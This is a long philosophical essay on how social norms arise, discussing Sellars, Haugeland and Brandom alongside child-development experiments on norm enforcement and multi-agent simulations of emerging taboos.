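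Sellars later distinguished two kinds of rule, which helps with the case of the clerk's humming. Akagi illustrates the distinction with examples from a 1969 essay by Sellars. Rules of action concern what someone ought to do, such as keep a promise, and an agent satisfies them by acting because of the rule. Rules of criticism concern how something ought to be. For example, clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, and people ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved.

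A clock can't obey a rule, and nobody can feel sympathy just by deciding to. But a chiming clock that stays silent at a quarter past is faulty, and we might well criticize a man who felt nothing when his friend's wife died. Akagi notes that even this milder kind of correctness doesn't apply to falling chalk or dissolving salt.

On Sellars's view, a rule of criticism governs the child who says "This is red" when she sees a tomato, namely that English speakers ought to respond to red things in that sort of way. She can satisfy this rule without having heard of it, just as the clock can satisfy its own. But if she doesn't know the rule, it isn't clear how it could help explain what she says.

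Her trainers know it, and they reason that trainees ought to show a certain pattern and that they themselves ought therefore to do whatever is likely to bring it about. Similarly, someone who thinks that the clock ought to strike on the quarter hour concludes that he ought to wind it. Sellars writes, "Trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's." The child says "red" partly because her parents had a standard in mind and encouraged her when she met it, whereas nobody had a standard in mind for the clerk's humming.

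At first the child makes noises that sound like words, and we call them words only "by courtesy and anticipation". She says "This is a book" in the full sense once she has got the hang of how such utterances function. She also learns to respond to words as she responds to tables and tomatoes, by classifying them and reasoning about them. Then she can notice when she or her little brother has used a word wrongly. She can train other people and herself, and eventually propose new standards for the language.

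Sellars warns against picturing this as a layer cake, with talk about things at the bottom and talk about words added on top. The child fumbles with both at once and comes to master them together. This account adds detail to Ryle's remark that a trained recruit becomes a judge of his own performance, learning to criticize himself as his instructor used to.

### Whether training settles the pattern

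Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000, passed the same tests as everyone else, and we can suppose his teacher praised him just as often. Any finite course of rewards fits many patterns, so reinforcement alone doesn't determine which one he has learned. Sellars can answer that the pupil ought to have written 1002 because the teacher had adding two in mind. He can't give this answer for the bees, since they have no teacher.

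That explains why we side with the teacher, but it relies on her understanding of "add two", which she too learned from a finite number of sums and a finite amount of praise. Sellars says that patterns must include what Wittgenstein calls "knowing how to go on", and need not be routines. This makes the notion of a pattern broad enough for language, but it doesn't explain how training on some cases could settle the rest.

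Training can also instill the wrong pattern. Suppose a child calls the family cat a dog, and her parents are so charmed that they reward it every time. Selective reinforcement now explains why she calls the cat a dog, but she is still wrong, because the rule of criticism for English speakers determines what she should say. Sellars needs both the reinforcement and the rule, and he doesn't derive the rule from the reinforcement.

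It is also not obvious that children learn language mainly by reinforcement. Olen argues that Sellars's account of meaning succeeds or fails with behaviorism. The psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon cast doubt on the behaviorist account of language learning in *Derivational Complexity and Order of Acquisition in Child Speech* (1970), which examined how parents responded to three young children. The parents' approval depended mostly on whether a remark was true, not whether it was grammatical. When one girl said of her mother, "He a girl," her mother told her that was right. But a grammatical remark met with disapproval because the child had called a lighthouse a farmhouse.

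The children learned grammar anyway. This is a problem for the view that approval and disapproval teach every pattern in a language. It is less of a problem for what Sellars says about "red" and "book", because a parent who objects to "farmhouse" is correcting an entry transition. Sellars could also give up some of the psychology. His contrast between intending a pattern and fitting it by accident requires that something make the child's speech fit the pattern *because* it is the pattern of English. Reward can do this, and an inborn readiness to pick up the speech around her might too.

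### The first trainers

If every speaker learned from trainers who already knew the rules, there could have been no first speakers. The first bee dances did not occur because of the pattern they fit, which suggests how language could have begun without such trainers. Sellars allows that pattern-governed behavior can arise by natural selection as well as by deliberate training. Early humans might have had useful patterns of calls before anyone thought about how the calls ought to go. Adults could have trained children without meaning to, by running when a child gave the usual alarm and ignoring her other cries.

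That would account for the patterns, but it is less clear that anyone in such a group would have been calling correctly or incorrectly. Akagi treats natural selection as one of the pressures that can make behavior pattern-governed, and groups the bees' dances with well-kept clocks. A bee that dances badly may well be defective, as a clock can be. But selection favors whatever helps animals leave descendants. A tendency to give false alarms to scare rivals away from food could spread just as a tendency to give true ones could, and we wouldn't conclude that the alarm call was correct when there was no danger.

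Sellars's trainers bring in a richer sort of correctness, but they can't have existed before language did. They reason from how trainees ought to speak to what they themselves ought to do. This takes concepts, which Sellars says they acquired by learning a language. Gauker notes that a rule of action binds only someone who can represent the conditions under which it applies, and he thinks Sellars wrongly extends this requirement to conversation in general. When a tourist asks him the way to St. Peter's church, Gauker gives directions without deliberating about the tourist's intentions or about any rule for answering.

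Perhaps ordinary teaching is like that too. A father who says "No, that's a cow" need not have reasoned from a rule of criticism to a rule of action. If people can correct one another without having a rule in mind, the first trainers did not need to know any rules. But then we have to explain what makes the father's "No" a correction, since a loud noise might have discouraged the child just as well.

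## Imitation and censure as a source of social norms

The father says "No" when his daughter calls a cow a dog. He would also object if her brother did it, and so would the neighbors, which distinguishes his "No" from a chance noise. In *Heidegger on Being a Person* (1982), John Haugeland tries to explain norms by this pressure to do as others do, without assuming that anyone has a rule in mind. He presents the account as a free-wheeling interpretation of Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), but we can assess it without deciding whether Heidegger held it.

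### Herds of dispositions

Haugeland imagines a community of creatures that are conformists by nature. They imitate one another and are censorious, meaning they try to make their neighbors act alike and to suppress variation. They only need to be able to respond differently to different things and to change one another's dispositions more or less permanently, for example through rewards and punishments. They don't need to think, reason or speak.

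Suppose that in a group of creatures, some greet each other by raising the right hand and others by raising the left. The young copy the greeting they see most, and any creature that sees an unfamiliar greeting shoves whoever made it. If right-handers start with a small majority, left-handers will be shoved more often, and before long almost everyone will raise the right hand. The young then learn this greeting and shove anyone who departs from it, so the greeting can outlast the creatures that began it.

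Haugeland compares conformism to herding. Animals that seek company form separate herds, but their taste for company doesn't determine how many herds there are or where they graze. Conformism likewise makes dispositions cluster, while chance and other factors determine where the clusters lie. Creatures that raise the right hand could as easily have ended up raising the left. Haugeland calls the clusters norms because censure produces and maintains them. He says this gives them "a de facto normative force", so that raising the left hand is unacceptable in the community as well as unusual.

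Norms of this kind differ from conventions as David Lewis defined them in *Convention* (1969). People keep to a Lewis convention, such as driving on the right, because each does better by doing what the others already do. Haugeland's creatures don't calculate, and their norms may not benefit them at all, so his account can include the club's useless handshake.

A disposition to do something is a disposition to do it in certain circumstances, so the creatures must also sort circumstances in similar ways. Haugeland imagines chess without a written rulebook. Players object if someone slides the king across the board or leaves it under attack, so they must treat the same piece as the king each time. That piece is the king because of its role in all these norms. Tools have proper uses for the same reason. A person who carves graffiti with a screwdriver misuses it, however well the carving turns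 out. An ape that reaches for bananas with a stick can fail to get them, but Haugeland thinks it cannot misuse the stick.

In *The Intentionality All-Stars* (1990), Haugeland sorts rival accounts of how thoughts and words can be about things by giving each a position on a baseball team. Neo-Cartesians start from representations in the head, neo-behaviorists from patterns in a creature's behavior, and neo-pragmatists from social practices. The conformist story belongs with the neo-pragmatists because it treats words as a special kind of equipment that people can use properly or improperly.

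### What censure adds to regularity

The clerk's colleagues object when he leaves a form unstamped, but not when he stops humming. Haugeland can therefore count stamping as a norm and humming as a mere habit. He can also allow that a person is disposed to make mistakes, such as the clerk's tendency to miss stuck forms, which lies outside the cluster and which his colleagues complain about.

In Haugeland's account, nobody needs to have designed the standard. Sellars's trainers work out how trainees ought to speak before they train them, whereas Haugeland's creatures simply push one another to conform, so they could have had norms before they had language. They can also correct themselves, because a conformist that is disposed to do something in given circumstances is also disposed to censure failures to do it, including, as Haugeland points out, its own.

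Censure also has to change whoever is responsible. Haugeland illustrates this with a community whose members are whole beehives. Suppose one bee visits a forbidden flower, and stinging any other bee from her hive discourages whatever the hive's bees have been doing. The community can then hold the hive to account for what one bee did, much as parents spank a child's bottom for what its fingers stole. The responsible party is whatever is punished and learns from the punishment. Having a role is not enough, since nobody censures a screwdriver for working badly.

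Imitation and censure can conflict, though. In the office with the dirty cups, nearly everyone does what everyone censures, and the norm agrees with the censure. Brandom also starts from responses such as censure, but he objects to accounts that reduce them to reinforcement.

Haugeland's creatures must also agree about what counts as acting alike. The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 thinks he is doing what his teacher did. Haugeland can reply that the other members of the community group the pupil's answer with the wrong ones and censure it. This works as long as nearly everyone else is disposed to write 1002, but then their shared dispositions are the final standard, and the restaurant bill example showed that a whole group can be wrong. Haugeland later saw a difficulty here himself, and *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes his argument that objectivity requires that people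 can perform properly by their community's norms "and still get their objects wrong".

### Children who correct a puppet

If people are censorious by nature, small children should object to deviations that do them no harm. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested this in *The Sources of Normativity* with a hand puppet called Max. In their first study, 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from German daycare centers learned simple games. In one, "daxing", a player pushes a block across a board with a wooden bat until it falls into a gutter. The experimenter also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. Then Max announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control version, the experimenter presented pushing and tipping as equally good options without naming a game, and Max tipped the board as before.

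Three-year-olds often objected in normative language, such as "No! It does not go like this!", and did so more when tipping was a mistake than when it wasn't. Two-year-olds did not reliably show this difference, but when commands such as "Take the stick!" were also counted, both age groups protested more at the mistake.

In the next study, 24 other three-year-olds all learned the game, and Max then ignored it and built with the blocks. They protested much more if he had said he was going to dax than if he had said he would rather build. A simpler version with 24 two-year-olds gave a similar result, though these children used almost no normative words when they protested. Evidently, the children objected to building only when the person doing it had joined the game.

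An adult had told these children how the game went, but Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) left out the instruction in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, which reports two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. In the second, an adult took junk out of a trash bag, laughed at it and did something pointless with it, such as pulling a piece of bark toward herself with a hooked branch. She was a companion who first said "Look!" to some children, and a stranger at another table to others, acting either deliberately or apparently by accident. A puppet then got the same result by different means, for example by laying the branch on top of the bark and dragging it.

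Each child had four chances to protest. On average, children protested 0.94 times after the companion's demonstration, 0.81 times after the stranger's deliberate action and 0.19 times after the accident. In the first experiment, where the objects came from the adult's own bag, the averages were 1.56, 1.13 and 0.38. So the children usually let the puppet carry on. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some were too shy to intervene.

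Even so, the children's protests are striking. They had seen the action only once, so there was no regularity to pick up, and nobody had rewarded them for copying it. There was no norm about pulling bark either, so their normative attitudes corresponded to no normative status. Haugeland's creatures censure departures from what their neighbors generally do, but these children were ready to censure a departure from what one woman had done with some rubbish. Enough children with this disposition could turn one person's passing whim into a custom.

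All of these children lived in Germany, whereas Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2021), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. Three were urban (Leipzig in Germany, Pune in India and La Plata in Argentina) and five were rural, including the Haiǁom of Namibia, hunter-gatherers who had recently settled. Half the children learned from a video to sort objects by shape and half by color, and both videos presented the rule as the way to play the game. One child then watched another play. Children intervened about three and a half times as often when the player had learned the other rule as when both had learned the same one.

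The average was higher in every society, though the difference was least certain in Leipzig. Haiǁom children intervened the most and Leipzig children the least. The researchers had expected city children to intervene more, and thought the Haiǁom might not intervene at all. They explain in Medical Xpress (2021) that they had assumed people in small communities, who all know one another, could rely on reputation instead.

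Children in the five rural societies gave commands much more often than they appealed to a rule, while city children did both about equally. Haiǁom children relied mainly on actions and gestures. A child can treat a move as wrong by taking the block away, which fits Brandom's idea of an attitude that people need not put into words. This is also a reason not to measure children's grasp of norms only by their use of words like "wrong" and "should".

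Neither child in a mismatched pair had broken the rule she had learned, and no adult told them which rule was right. Twenty of the 188 players changed how they sorted, and the observers' interventions helped predict which players would adopt the observer's rule. On Haugeland's account, censure must change people's dispositions, and in this study censure sometimes seems to have done so within a single session.

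### Surprise, helpfulness and deference

A child gains nothing by correcting Max. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) take this as a sign that children may identify with their culture's norms beyond their own interests. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) call children's grasp of norms agent-neutral, meaning that children apply a norm to anyone who takes part in the activity.

Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, are not convinced, because they think a child who protests might be siding with an adult whom Max has disobeyed, helping him with something he can't do, or reacting to the mismatch between what he says and what he does. To test the last idea, they acted out scenes at a toy traffic light for 37 children aged three to five, nearly all of whom knew the rules about red and green. When a toy child crossed on red, only five children commented, and only one used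 normative words. When a toy child announced that it would cross the road and then crossed a yard instead, which broke no traffic rule, 15 children commented and six used normative words. Using toys did not in itself keep the children quiet, since 15 of 32 children protested in normative language when Brandl and colleagues staged daxing with miniature figures.

This is a serious problem for the original daxing experiments, even the second study, because Max said he would dax and then built. It is less of a problem for the bark and the branch, where the puppet announced only "Now I have that!" Surprise at seeing something done differently also doesn't easily explain why children protested less after an accident, since they had seen the adult make the same movement.

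Helpfulness explains children's normative protest less well than it seems to. Brandl and colleagues cite a study in which Turkish toddlers protested no less when a puppet couldn't play properly because its hands were tied, and conclude that such protest may not be specific to violations of norms. But treating a performance as incorrect doesn't require blaming the performer. A tennis serve into the net is a fault even if the server has a sprained wrist. Max also needed no help getting the block into the gutter, because tipping the board did that. A child who helps him to dax *properly* already distinguishes right from wrong ways of daxing.

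Deference is harder to rule out, since an adult supplied the model in all the puppet experiments. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) report that children also enforce norms they have created themselves, starting at around the same age as they begin to enforce norms created by adults. It would be odd to explain that as obedience. Brandl and colleagues imagine a girl, Ronnie, whose bedtime is eight o'clock. When her mother comes early to turn off the light, Ronnie points at the clock, holding her mother to a rule that binds them both. If Ronnie understood only that she must do what her mother says, the clock would be irrelevant.

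*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a different objection, that the rules defining a game are not social norms, so children's grasp of them is little evidence about social norms. This matters if we want to know when children understand obligations to other people, but it matters less for Brandom's notion of a norm, which also covers moves in a game.

The protests are therefore fairly good evidence that many three-year-olds treat performances as incorrect, at least in simple games. They don't show whether a child thinks that other people expect her to follow the rule too, or whether people are censorious by nature, as Haugeland's creatures are. A three-year-old has already heard many corrections, and the Medical Xpress article on the eight-society study lists how children learn to intervene as a question for future work.

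### A pointless taboo

Computer scientists can simulate something like the formation of a norm over generations, which is hard for psychologists to observe. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Raphael Köster and colleagues had software agents learn by trial and error to gather berries. One kind was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, so the agents had trouble learning what had harmed them. In some runs, the poisonous berry was taboo and agents could punish others for eating it, which helped them learn to avoid it.

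The researchers next added a pointless taboo on a harmless berry. The group did better overall with both taboos than with the useful one alone. The extra violations gave agents more practice at punishing, and agents learned to comply only once others had learned to enforce.

The result supports Haugeland's claim that a norm need not be beneficial in itself, and suggests that a pointless norm can still help a group maintain a useful one. But it does not show that censure can create a standard, because the researchers chose the taboos. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2023), Eugene Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues did not specify the norms in advance. Their agents could observe every punishment in the group, learned from these to classify behavior as approved or disapproved, and had a built-in motive to punish as the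 group did. Shared norms emerged. This is close to Haugeland's story, since the agents imitated one another's censure. An act violates a norm in that simulation if the group has come to punish it, so the group as a whole could never punish an act by mistake.

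## Reward, punishment and the regress of sanctions

Brandom develops a story of Haugeland's to examine the idea that treating an act as wrong simply is punishing it. He imagines a community of early hominids who do not yet have language. They let a member enter a certain hut if he shows a leaf from the right sort of tree, and beat him with sticks if he enters without showing one.

The hominids treat the leaf as a kind of ticket, although they could not explain what a ticket is. The beatings they give are therefore good candidates for unspoken normative attitudes. Brandom calls such responses sanctions. *Implicit Norms* (Salis 2019) explains that sanctions can be positive as well as negative, so the hominids might also share food with anyone who shows the leaf.

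On this proposal, entering without a leaf is incorrect because the hominids treat it as incorrect, which they do by sanctioning it. If sanctioning is just hitting people or feeding them, a zoologist could describe the whole practice without using words like "wrong" or "ought", and we would have explained norms entirely in terms of behavior. Brandom accepts that people can treat an act as wrong by sanctioning it, but he denies, for two reasons, that we can explain sanctioning merely as behavior that discourages or encourages other behavior.

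### Fifty approvals

Suppose the clerk with the 50 stamped forms has a supervisor, who nodded each time he stamped one. We can't tell from her nods whether he should stamp form 51, the first to run over 100 pages. Every stamping she approved fits both "Stamp every form" and "Stamp every form under 100 pages and no others", so her approvals fit both rules too, and we can gerrymander them as easily as his stampings.

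Disapproval has the same limits. If she once scowled because he left a 30-page form unstamped, her scowl doesn't distinguish the two rules, because both required him to stamp it. Only her response to a long form could do that, and she has never seen him handle one. If she nodded at form 51, the same question would arise about longer forms.

It can also be unclear what a punishment was for. Salis discusses an example from Anandi Hattiangadi's *Making It Implicit* (2003), in which John points at something and tells Emma, "That's red." This disposes Emma to punish him in some circumstances, and later she does. Hattiangadi asks which commitment he has violated, since it might be a commitment to say "That's not blue" or one to say "That's not grue". ("Grue" is Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.) Similarly, if a hominid is beaten after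 entering the hut at night, singing and without a leaf, we can't tell from the beating which of these things he did wrong.

The blog post *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) suggests that Brandom could settle for less than a single, fully determinate norm. People's dispositions rule out some of the norms that fit their past behavior, and their sanctions rule out more. What is left might be determinate enough for us to say what people mean. This is a sensible reply to the gerrymandering objection, since nobody needs the rule for stamping to cover every conceivable form. But the supervisor might still be wrong to approve what she does, even if we knew exactly what she would approve.

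### Mistaken punishments

A woman shows the right leaf at the hut, but the guard mistakes it for a leaf from another tree and beats her. Later he falls asleep, and a man without a leaf slips in and is never found out. If an act is incorrect just when someone punishes it, the woman acted incorrectly and the man did not.

Brandom concludes that an incorrect act is one that *deserves* punishment, whether or not anyone punishes it. This classifies both visitors correctly. But to say that an act deserves punishment is to say that it would be correct to punish it, so we have explained one kind of correctness by another and still need to explain what makes a punishment correct. On the same account, the guard was wrong to beat the woman if he deserves punishment for it. If another hominid hits him for it, whether she is right to do so depends on whether she deserves punishment, and so on. Kiesselbach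 notes that appealing to another agent's sanctions looks question-begging, because we would have to ask the same question about that agent.

We could try to stop the series by saying that a punishment is correct if nobody in fact punishes it. The others may have been asleep, though, or they may have made the guard's mistake about the leaf. (Some philosophers stop at the verdict of the whole community, which has problems of its own.)

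Looking at the effects of punishment doesn't help either. As conditioning, the guard's beating may discourage the woman from bringing the right leaf just as effectively as a beating would have discouraged the man from coming without one, even though only the man deserved to be beaten.

### Barred from the festival

Suppose the community punishes the man who enters without a leaf by barring him from its weekly festival rather than beating him. He can walk to the festival as easily as before, but he is no longer entitled to attend. We cannot describe this punishment without normative words, because it consists in a change to what he may do.

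Brandom calls this an internal sanction. An external sanction, such as a beating, is one we can describe without normative words. If the man goes to the festival anyway, the community might beat him. The norm about the hut would then rest on the norm about the festival, which would rest on the beating. But the community could take away another entitlement, such as his right to a share of the next hunt, and if he ignored that too, it could take away a further one. Brandom sees no reason why every such chain must end in an external sanction.

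Organized sport has similar chains. A soccer player who receives a second yellow card loses his right to stay on the field. If he refuses to leave, the referee can abandon the match, and the league may award it to the other team. A club whose players keep doing this might lose its place in the league. Stewards may eventually carry the player off, but his staying on is a violation because he has lost his right to play.

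If all the chains are like this, then whenever we explain a norm by its sanctions, we mention another norm. Brandom calls this "norms all the way down". Salis, who defends the idea, thinks it applies even to beatings. Where people already hold one another to expectations, a blow can count as a sanction because of how it changes the offender's standing, just as a piece of red plastic changes a player's status when a referee holds it up.

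Heath (2001), in *Brandom et les sources de la normativité*, doubts that ordinary sanctions are internal. Salis reports Heath's example of a parent who won't pass a child the potatoes until the child asks nicely. We can describe the child going without potatoes in non-normative words. Heath seems right about how people start out, since toddlers have few entitlements and don't much mind losing them. But Brandom can agree that children first learn norms through external sanctions and still deny that the norms consist in those sanctions.

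A more serious difficulty with the festival case is that if everyone gave the barred man the usual welcome and food, and nobody reproached him then or afterward, it would be hard to say what barring him had amounted to. An internal sanction therefore seems to need some difference in how people behave, even if it isn't the same as that difference.

### Whether the regress is harmless

The regress of rules was vicious because each rule depended on the next, but the regress of sanctions creates no similar problem for people taking part in the practice. The guard doesn't have to work out whether he would deserve punishment for using his stick before he lifts it. He looks at the leaf and responds, and he can do this well or badly without consulting anything.

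It is less clear what makes his response right. Brandom might mean only that entering the hut is wrong *if and only if* it would be right to punish it. An endless series of such equivalences is as harmless as the series of truths about snow, but it explains very little. He might instead mean that entering is wrong *because* it would be right to punish it. Then each norm depends on the next, as each notice did in the office, and the series looks vicious again. This reading also seems to reverse the order of explanation, since we would ordinarily say that the hominids are right to punish the man because he had no leaf.

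Kiesselbach repeats a comparison from Gideon Rosen's *Who Makes the Rules Around Here?* (1997). A painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if it is correct to attribute it to Vermeer. This is true, but it doesn't explain what makes the painting a Vermeer, because the explanation has to mention that Vermeer painted it.

Brandom more or less accepts that his account is circular in this way. In a passage that Kiesselbach quotes from late in *Making It Explicit*, he writes that we can replace talk of normative statuses only with talk of how people *ought* to adopt and change their attitudes, not with talk of the attitudes they actually have or of regularities in those attitudes. His account then resembles an English dictionary, which defines English words in English. Such a dictionary is useful to people who know some English, and we can learn a good deal from Brandom's account about how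 norms relate to one another. But the account doesn't explain how norms could arise in a world that had none.

Kiesselbach thinks the circle reflects how people, including theorists, adjust to one another, and is not vicious. First, people's attitudes affect one another in feedback loops and tend to converge. Suppose that after the guard beats the woman, two others shove him and a third objects to the shoving. After enough evenings like this, they may all respond to leaves in the same way. Second, when we call a sanction appropriate, even as philosophers, we express an attitude of our own, which feeds into the loops too. If I say that the guard was wrong, I am siding with those who shoved him, rather than reporting on the practice from outside.

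This describes well how people use words like "wrong" to bring their responses into agreement, but it doesn't explain what it is for the answer they agree on to be right. The four friends at the restaurant agreed on $20 almost at once. Kiesselbach can say that they were wrong, and on his view he would then be joining their dispute, but this leaves open what would make him right.

### What norms presuppose and what they consist in

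Brandom answers the charge that norms must ultimately reduce to behavior by saying that norms *presuppose* regularities in behavior but don't *consist* in them. He compares this to measuring length, a comparison that comes from Wittgenstein's remark in the *Investigations* that what we call measuring partly depends on our getting fairly constant results.

If rulers stretched and shrank unpredictably, or if ten people measuring the same table always got ten different answers, nobody could have a practice of measuring tables. So when I say that a table is two meters long, I rely on many regularities in rulers and people. But my claim is about the table, not about those regularities. The table could be some other length even if everyone who measured it got two meters, since they might all have used the same faulty ruler.

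Norms are similar, on Brandom's view. If the hominids beat one another at random, they would have no norm about the hut. The norm exists only if they are disposed to respond to leaves in fairly regular ways. But saying that a man ought to show a leaf doesn't mean that others usually beat him if he doesn't. Salis uses this distinction to defend Brandom against the charge of falling back into regularism. Dispositions to sanction are necessary for the practice, but Brandom doesn't use them to explain what its norms are.

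The distinction is sound, and it answers the worry about the festival. People must treat the barred man differently at least some of the time, but barring him can still involve more than that. However, the comparison doesn't supply anything that corresponds to the table. We can say that everyone measured the table wrongly because it has a length regardless of what they found. Brandom thinks that we create norms, so no norm about the hut existed before the hominids began to respond to one another. If their responses don't constitute the norm, he has to explain what does.

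Trafford (2017), in *Reconstructing Intersubjective Norms*, thinks Brandom can avoid both regulism and regularism only by giving a non-circular account of sanctioning, and takes "norms all the way down" as a sign that he can't. On this reading, Brandom simply postulates that some performances are proper and others improper, and uses this to explain how people sanction one another. Trafford proposes instead that norms are just the regularities that emerge when people adjust to and correct one another. This avoids the circle, but it is a form of regularism, and it makes it hard to say that people have settled on a mistake.

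As Salis reports, Hattiangadi makes a similar point about the hominids, who can't yet think or speak and have only reliable dispositions to respond differently to different things. If that is all their sanctioning amounts to, we can gerrymander it. If they instead notice that a man isn't entitled to enter, his lack of entitlement must already exist, and Brandom can't easily say this if they create such statuses by sanctioning. If our own description of them makes the difference, their implicit norms depend on our explicit ones.

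Salis replies that Hattiangadi asks her question from outside the practice, and that people within it already know what Emma has punished John for. They often do, and an anthropologist watching from outside is badly placed to judge. But insiders ask such questions too. The supervisor may not know what she wants done with a folder that contains a form and three appendices, and the woman at the hut may not know why the guard hit her.

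Salis also argues that demanding an explanation in non-normative terms is mere prejudice. Causal explanations rely on notions such as necessity and disposition, and nobody has an uncontroversial account of those either, so Salis sees no reason to require one for "entitled" and "forbidden". This is a fair answer to someone who thinks normative words are too mysterious to use in a theory, but it doesn't help us find out whether the clerk should stamp form 51.

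Heath finds Brandom's argument about the source of norms inconclusive and offers his own account, based on social action. As Salis retells it, the account begins with two people whose actions lead each other to expect certain responses. Each then approves or disapproves of what the other does in light of those expectations. The guard's victim can object to his blow, and he can object to her objection, so the account doesn't need a third hominid to judge the second and a fourth to judge the third. The two may still share a mistaken expectation, but if only one of them has misread the leaf, the other can correct him.

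## Whether norms rest on the community or on individuals holding one another responsible

On an I-we account of norms, "correct" means what the community accepts, and a person makes a mistake when she departs from what "we" do or approve. If the guard and the woman he beat never agree about her leaf, they could ask everybody else at the hut. On this account, the community's answer would itself make one of them right.

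Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom’s Theory of the Institution of Norms*, names Kripke and the British philosopher Crispin Wright among those who turned to the community after giving up on both explicit rules and regularities. This I-we account is appealing because it explains how the man who always writes 54 for seven times eight can be wrong, since everyone else writes 56.

Brandom calls such accounts communal assessment theories and rejects them. One problem is that a whole community can be wrong, as the four friends were about the bill. Brandom also asks what it would be for a community to accept anything.

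### A town that disagrees about a ring

In an invented town of 100 people, a jeweler sells a ring made from a pale alloy of gold and silver. Sixty townspeople call the ring gold, and 40 say it isn't. The town has three assayers, whom everyone acknowledges as experts on metals. One says the ring is gold, and the other two disagree.

To find out what a community accepts, we have to combine its members' opinions into a single verdict. Brandom objects that communal theorists personify the community, when assenting and endorsing are primarily things individuals do.

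If we require unanimity, there is no correct answer about the ring, and there would be few correct answers about anything else, since a single resident could abolish a norm by dissenting. Brandom thinks universal agreement is too much to require.

When two townspeople disagree about whether a ring is gold, they don't take a vote. They take it to an assayer, who doesn't consider how many of their neighbors are on each side. A theorist who says the majority's verdict determines whether the ring is gold is therefore replacing the townspeople's standard with her own, when she meant to describe their practice.

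If we go by most of the assayers instead, the ring isn't gold. But then we need to know who counts as an expert. If the experts are whoever the townspeople in fact defer to, a swindler who won their trust could make it correct to call brass "gold" just by calling it that. Yet on finding him out, the townspeople would say that they should never have trusted him. If an expert is instead someone they *ought* to defer to, the swindler is excluded, but the theory is using one norm to explain another. Marchettoni, who is otherwise critical of Brandom, finds this objection reasonable, because we can't tell which uses of "gold" the theory counts as correct until we know who the experts are.

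Deciding who belongs to the community raises the same difficulty. Suppose the 40 dissenters all live in the miners' quarter, where people use "gold" only for the pure metal. If the miners count as a separate community, they all agree that the ring isn't gold, and the rest of the town all agree that it is. We can gerrymander communities as easily as regularities. We can't use a census to draw the line, since it would include babies and perhaps a visiting merchant who doesn't speak the language. We want to include the people who are answerable to the town's standard for "gold", and being answerable to a standard is a normative status.

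Communities do sometimes reach verdicts. Fossen points out in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism* that Brandom allows that some communities have meetings or authorized representatives, so the town council could pass a resolution about pale alloys. But the council speaks for the town only because certain people are entitled to vote and have followed the proper procedure.

These objections are strongest against someone who hoped to explain norms without presupposing any. A communal theorist who isn't attempting this can admit that membership and expertise are normative, just as Brandom admits that his own account has "norms all the way down". Against such a theorist, Brandom has to rely on his other points, that a whole community can be wrong and that a community's acceptance consists in what individuals do.

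### Buyer and seller

Brandom calls his alternative an I-thou account. It starts from two people, one who undertakes a commitment and another who attributes it to her. For Brandom, to undertake a commitment is to do something that entitles others to attribute it to you. A jeweler does this when she tells a customer, "This ring is gold." The customer attributes the commitment to her and can hold her to it, for example by demanding his money back if the ring isn't gold.

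He also interprets her claim in light of his own beliefs. Suppose he knows that nitric acid doesn't mark gold, and she has never heard of this test. He takes her to be committed to the claim that the acid won't mark the ring, though she wouldn't acknowledge that commitment. He therefore distinguishes what she is committed to from what she thinks she is committed to. She can make the same distinction about him when he tells her what he has promised his fiancée. On the I-we account, the distinction between being right and seeming right is one between the community and its members, whereas on Brandom's account each person draws it in dealing with another.

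Neither of them has the final say. Brandom writes, in a passage Fossen quotes, that none of these perspectives "is privileged in advance over any other". The people who hold them all distinguish what is correct from what somebody merely takes to be correct, but they don't all draw the line in the same place. To find out whether the ring is gold, they have to compare reasons case by case, which Brandom calls "a messy retail business".

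The assayers can still help. An online post, *The Space of Reasons*, quotes Brandom on a coin. A speaker decides whether to claim that the coin is copper, but metallurgical experts determine what she has committed herself to, and they have this authority because she recognizes them as experts. Likewise, the jeweler and her customer can submit their dispute to an assayer whom they both recognize. Either of them can later question whether he deserved that recognition, so Brandom doesn't have to define "correct" as whatever the assayer says.

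One might object that people who correct each other usually appeal to a "we". The customer says, "That isn't what we call gold," rather than "what I call gold." Likewise, each of the children who corrected each other's sorting had learned one rule as *the* way to play the game. Brandom can reply that a person may speak for the community and still be wrong. Even if the miners and their neighbors all said "we", we would still have to work out whose claim was better.

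Marchettoni doubts that moving from the community to individuals takes Brandom any further from regularism. He imagines drivers in traffic who honk to express disapproval, and argues that we could list what makes each of them honk in entirely non-normative terms. As with the beatings at the hut, we couldn't tell from such a list which honks were unfair, and the I-thou account relies on the distinction between fair and unfair honks rather than explaining it.

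### Jurors and lawyers

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas agrees that language is social, but thinks Brandom has misdescribed the relationship between speaker and interpreter. In his essay on Brandom's book, *From Kant to Hegel* (2000), he objects that Brandom treats the interpreter as "a public that assesses the utterance of a speaker" rather than as someone who owes the speaker an answer. Wanderer, in *Brandom’s Challenges*, quotes Habermas's example of a trial. The judges and jurors keep track of who has scored which points, while the lawyers address one another and expect one another to respond. Habermas thinks Brandom has modeled conversation on what the jury does. When the jeweler says that the ring is gold, she wants her customer to answer yes or no, and for Habermas the point of such exchanges is mutual understanding.

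In his published reply, *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom concedes that this is "on the whole a fair characterization". He mentions challenges as one element that goes beyond observation. But he denies that people need mutual understanding in Habermas's strong sense to do things together. He compares a conversation to ballroom dancing, in which one partner steps forward as the other steps back, rather than to soldiers marching in step. The jeweler and her customer can complete their sale while drawing different conclusions from "gold", as long as each can follow how the other uses the word.

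He also denies that mutual understanding is the point of language, because he thinks language as a whole has no point. It serves many purposes, but it also lets people conceive of purposes they could not have had without it. Sellars gave his imaginary pragmatist a similar answer.

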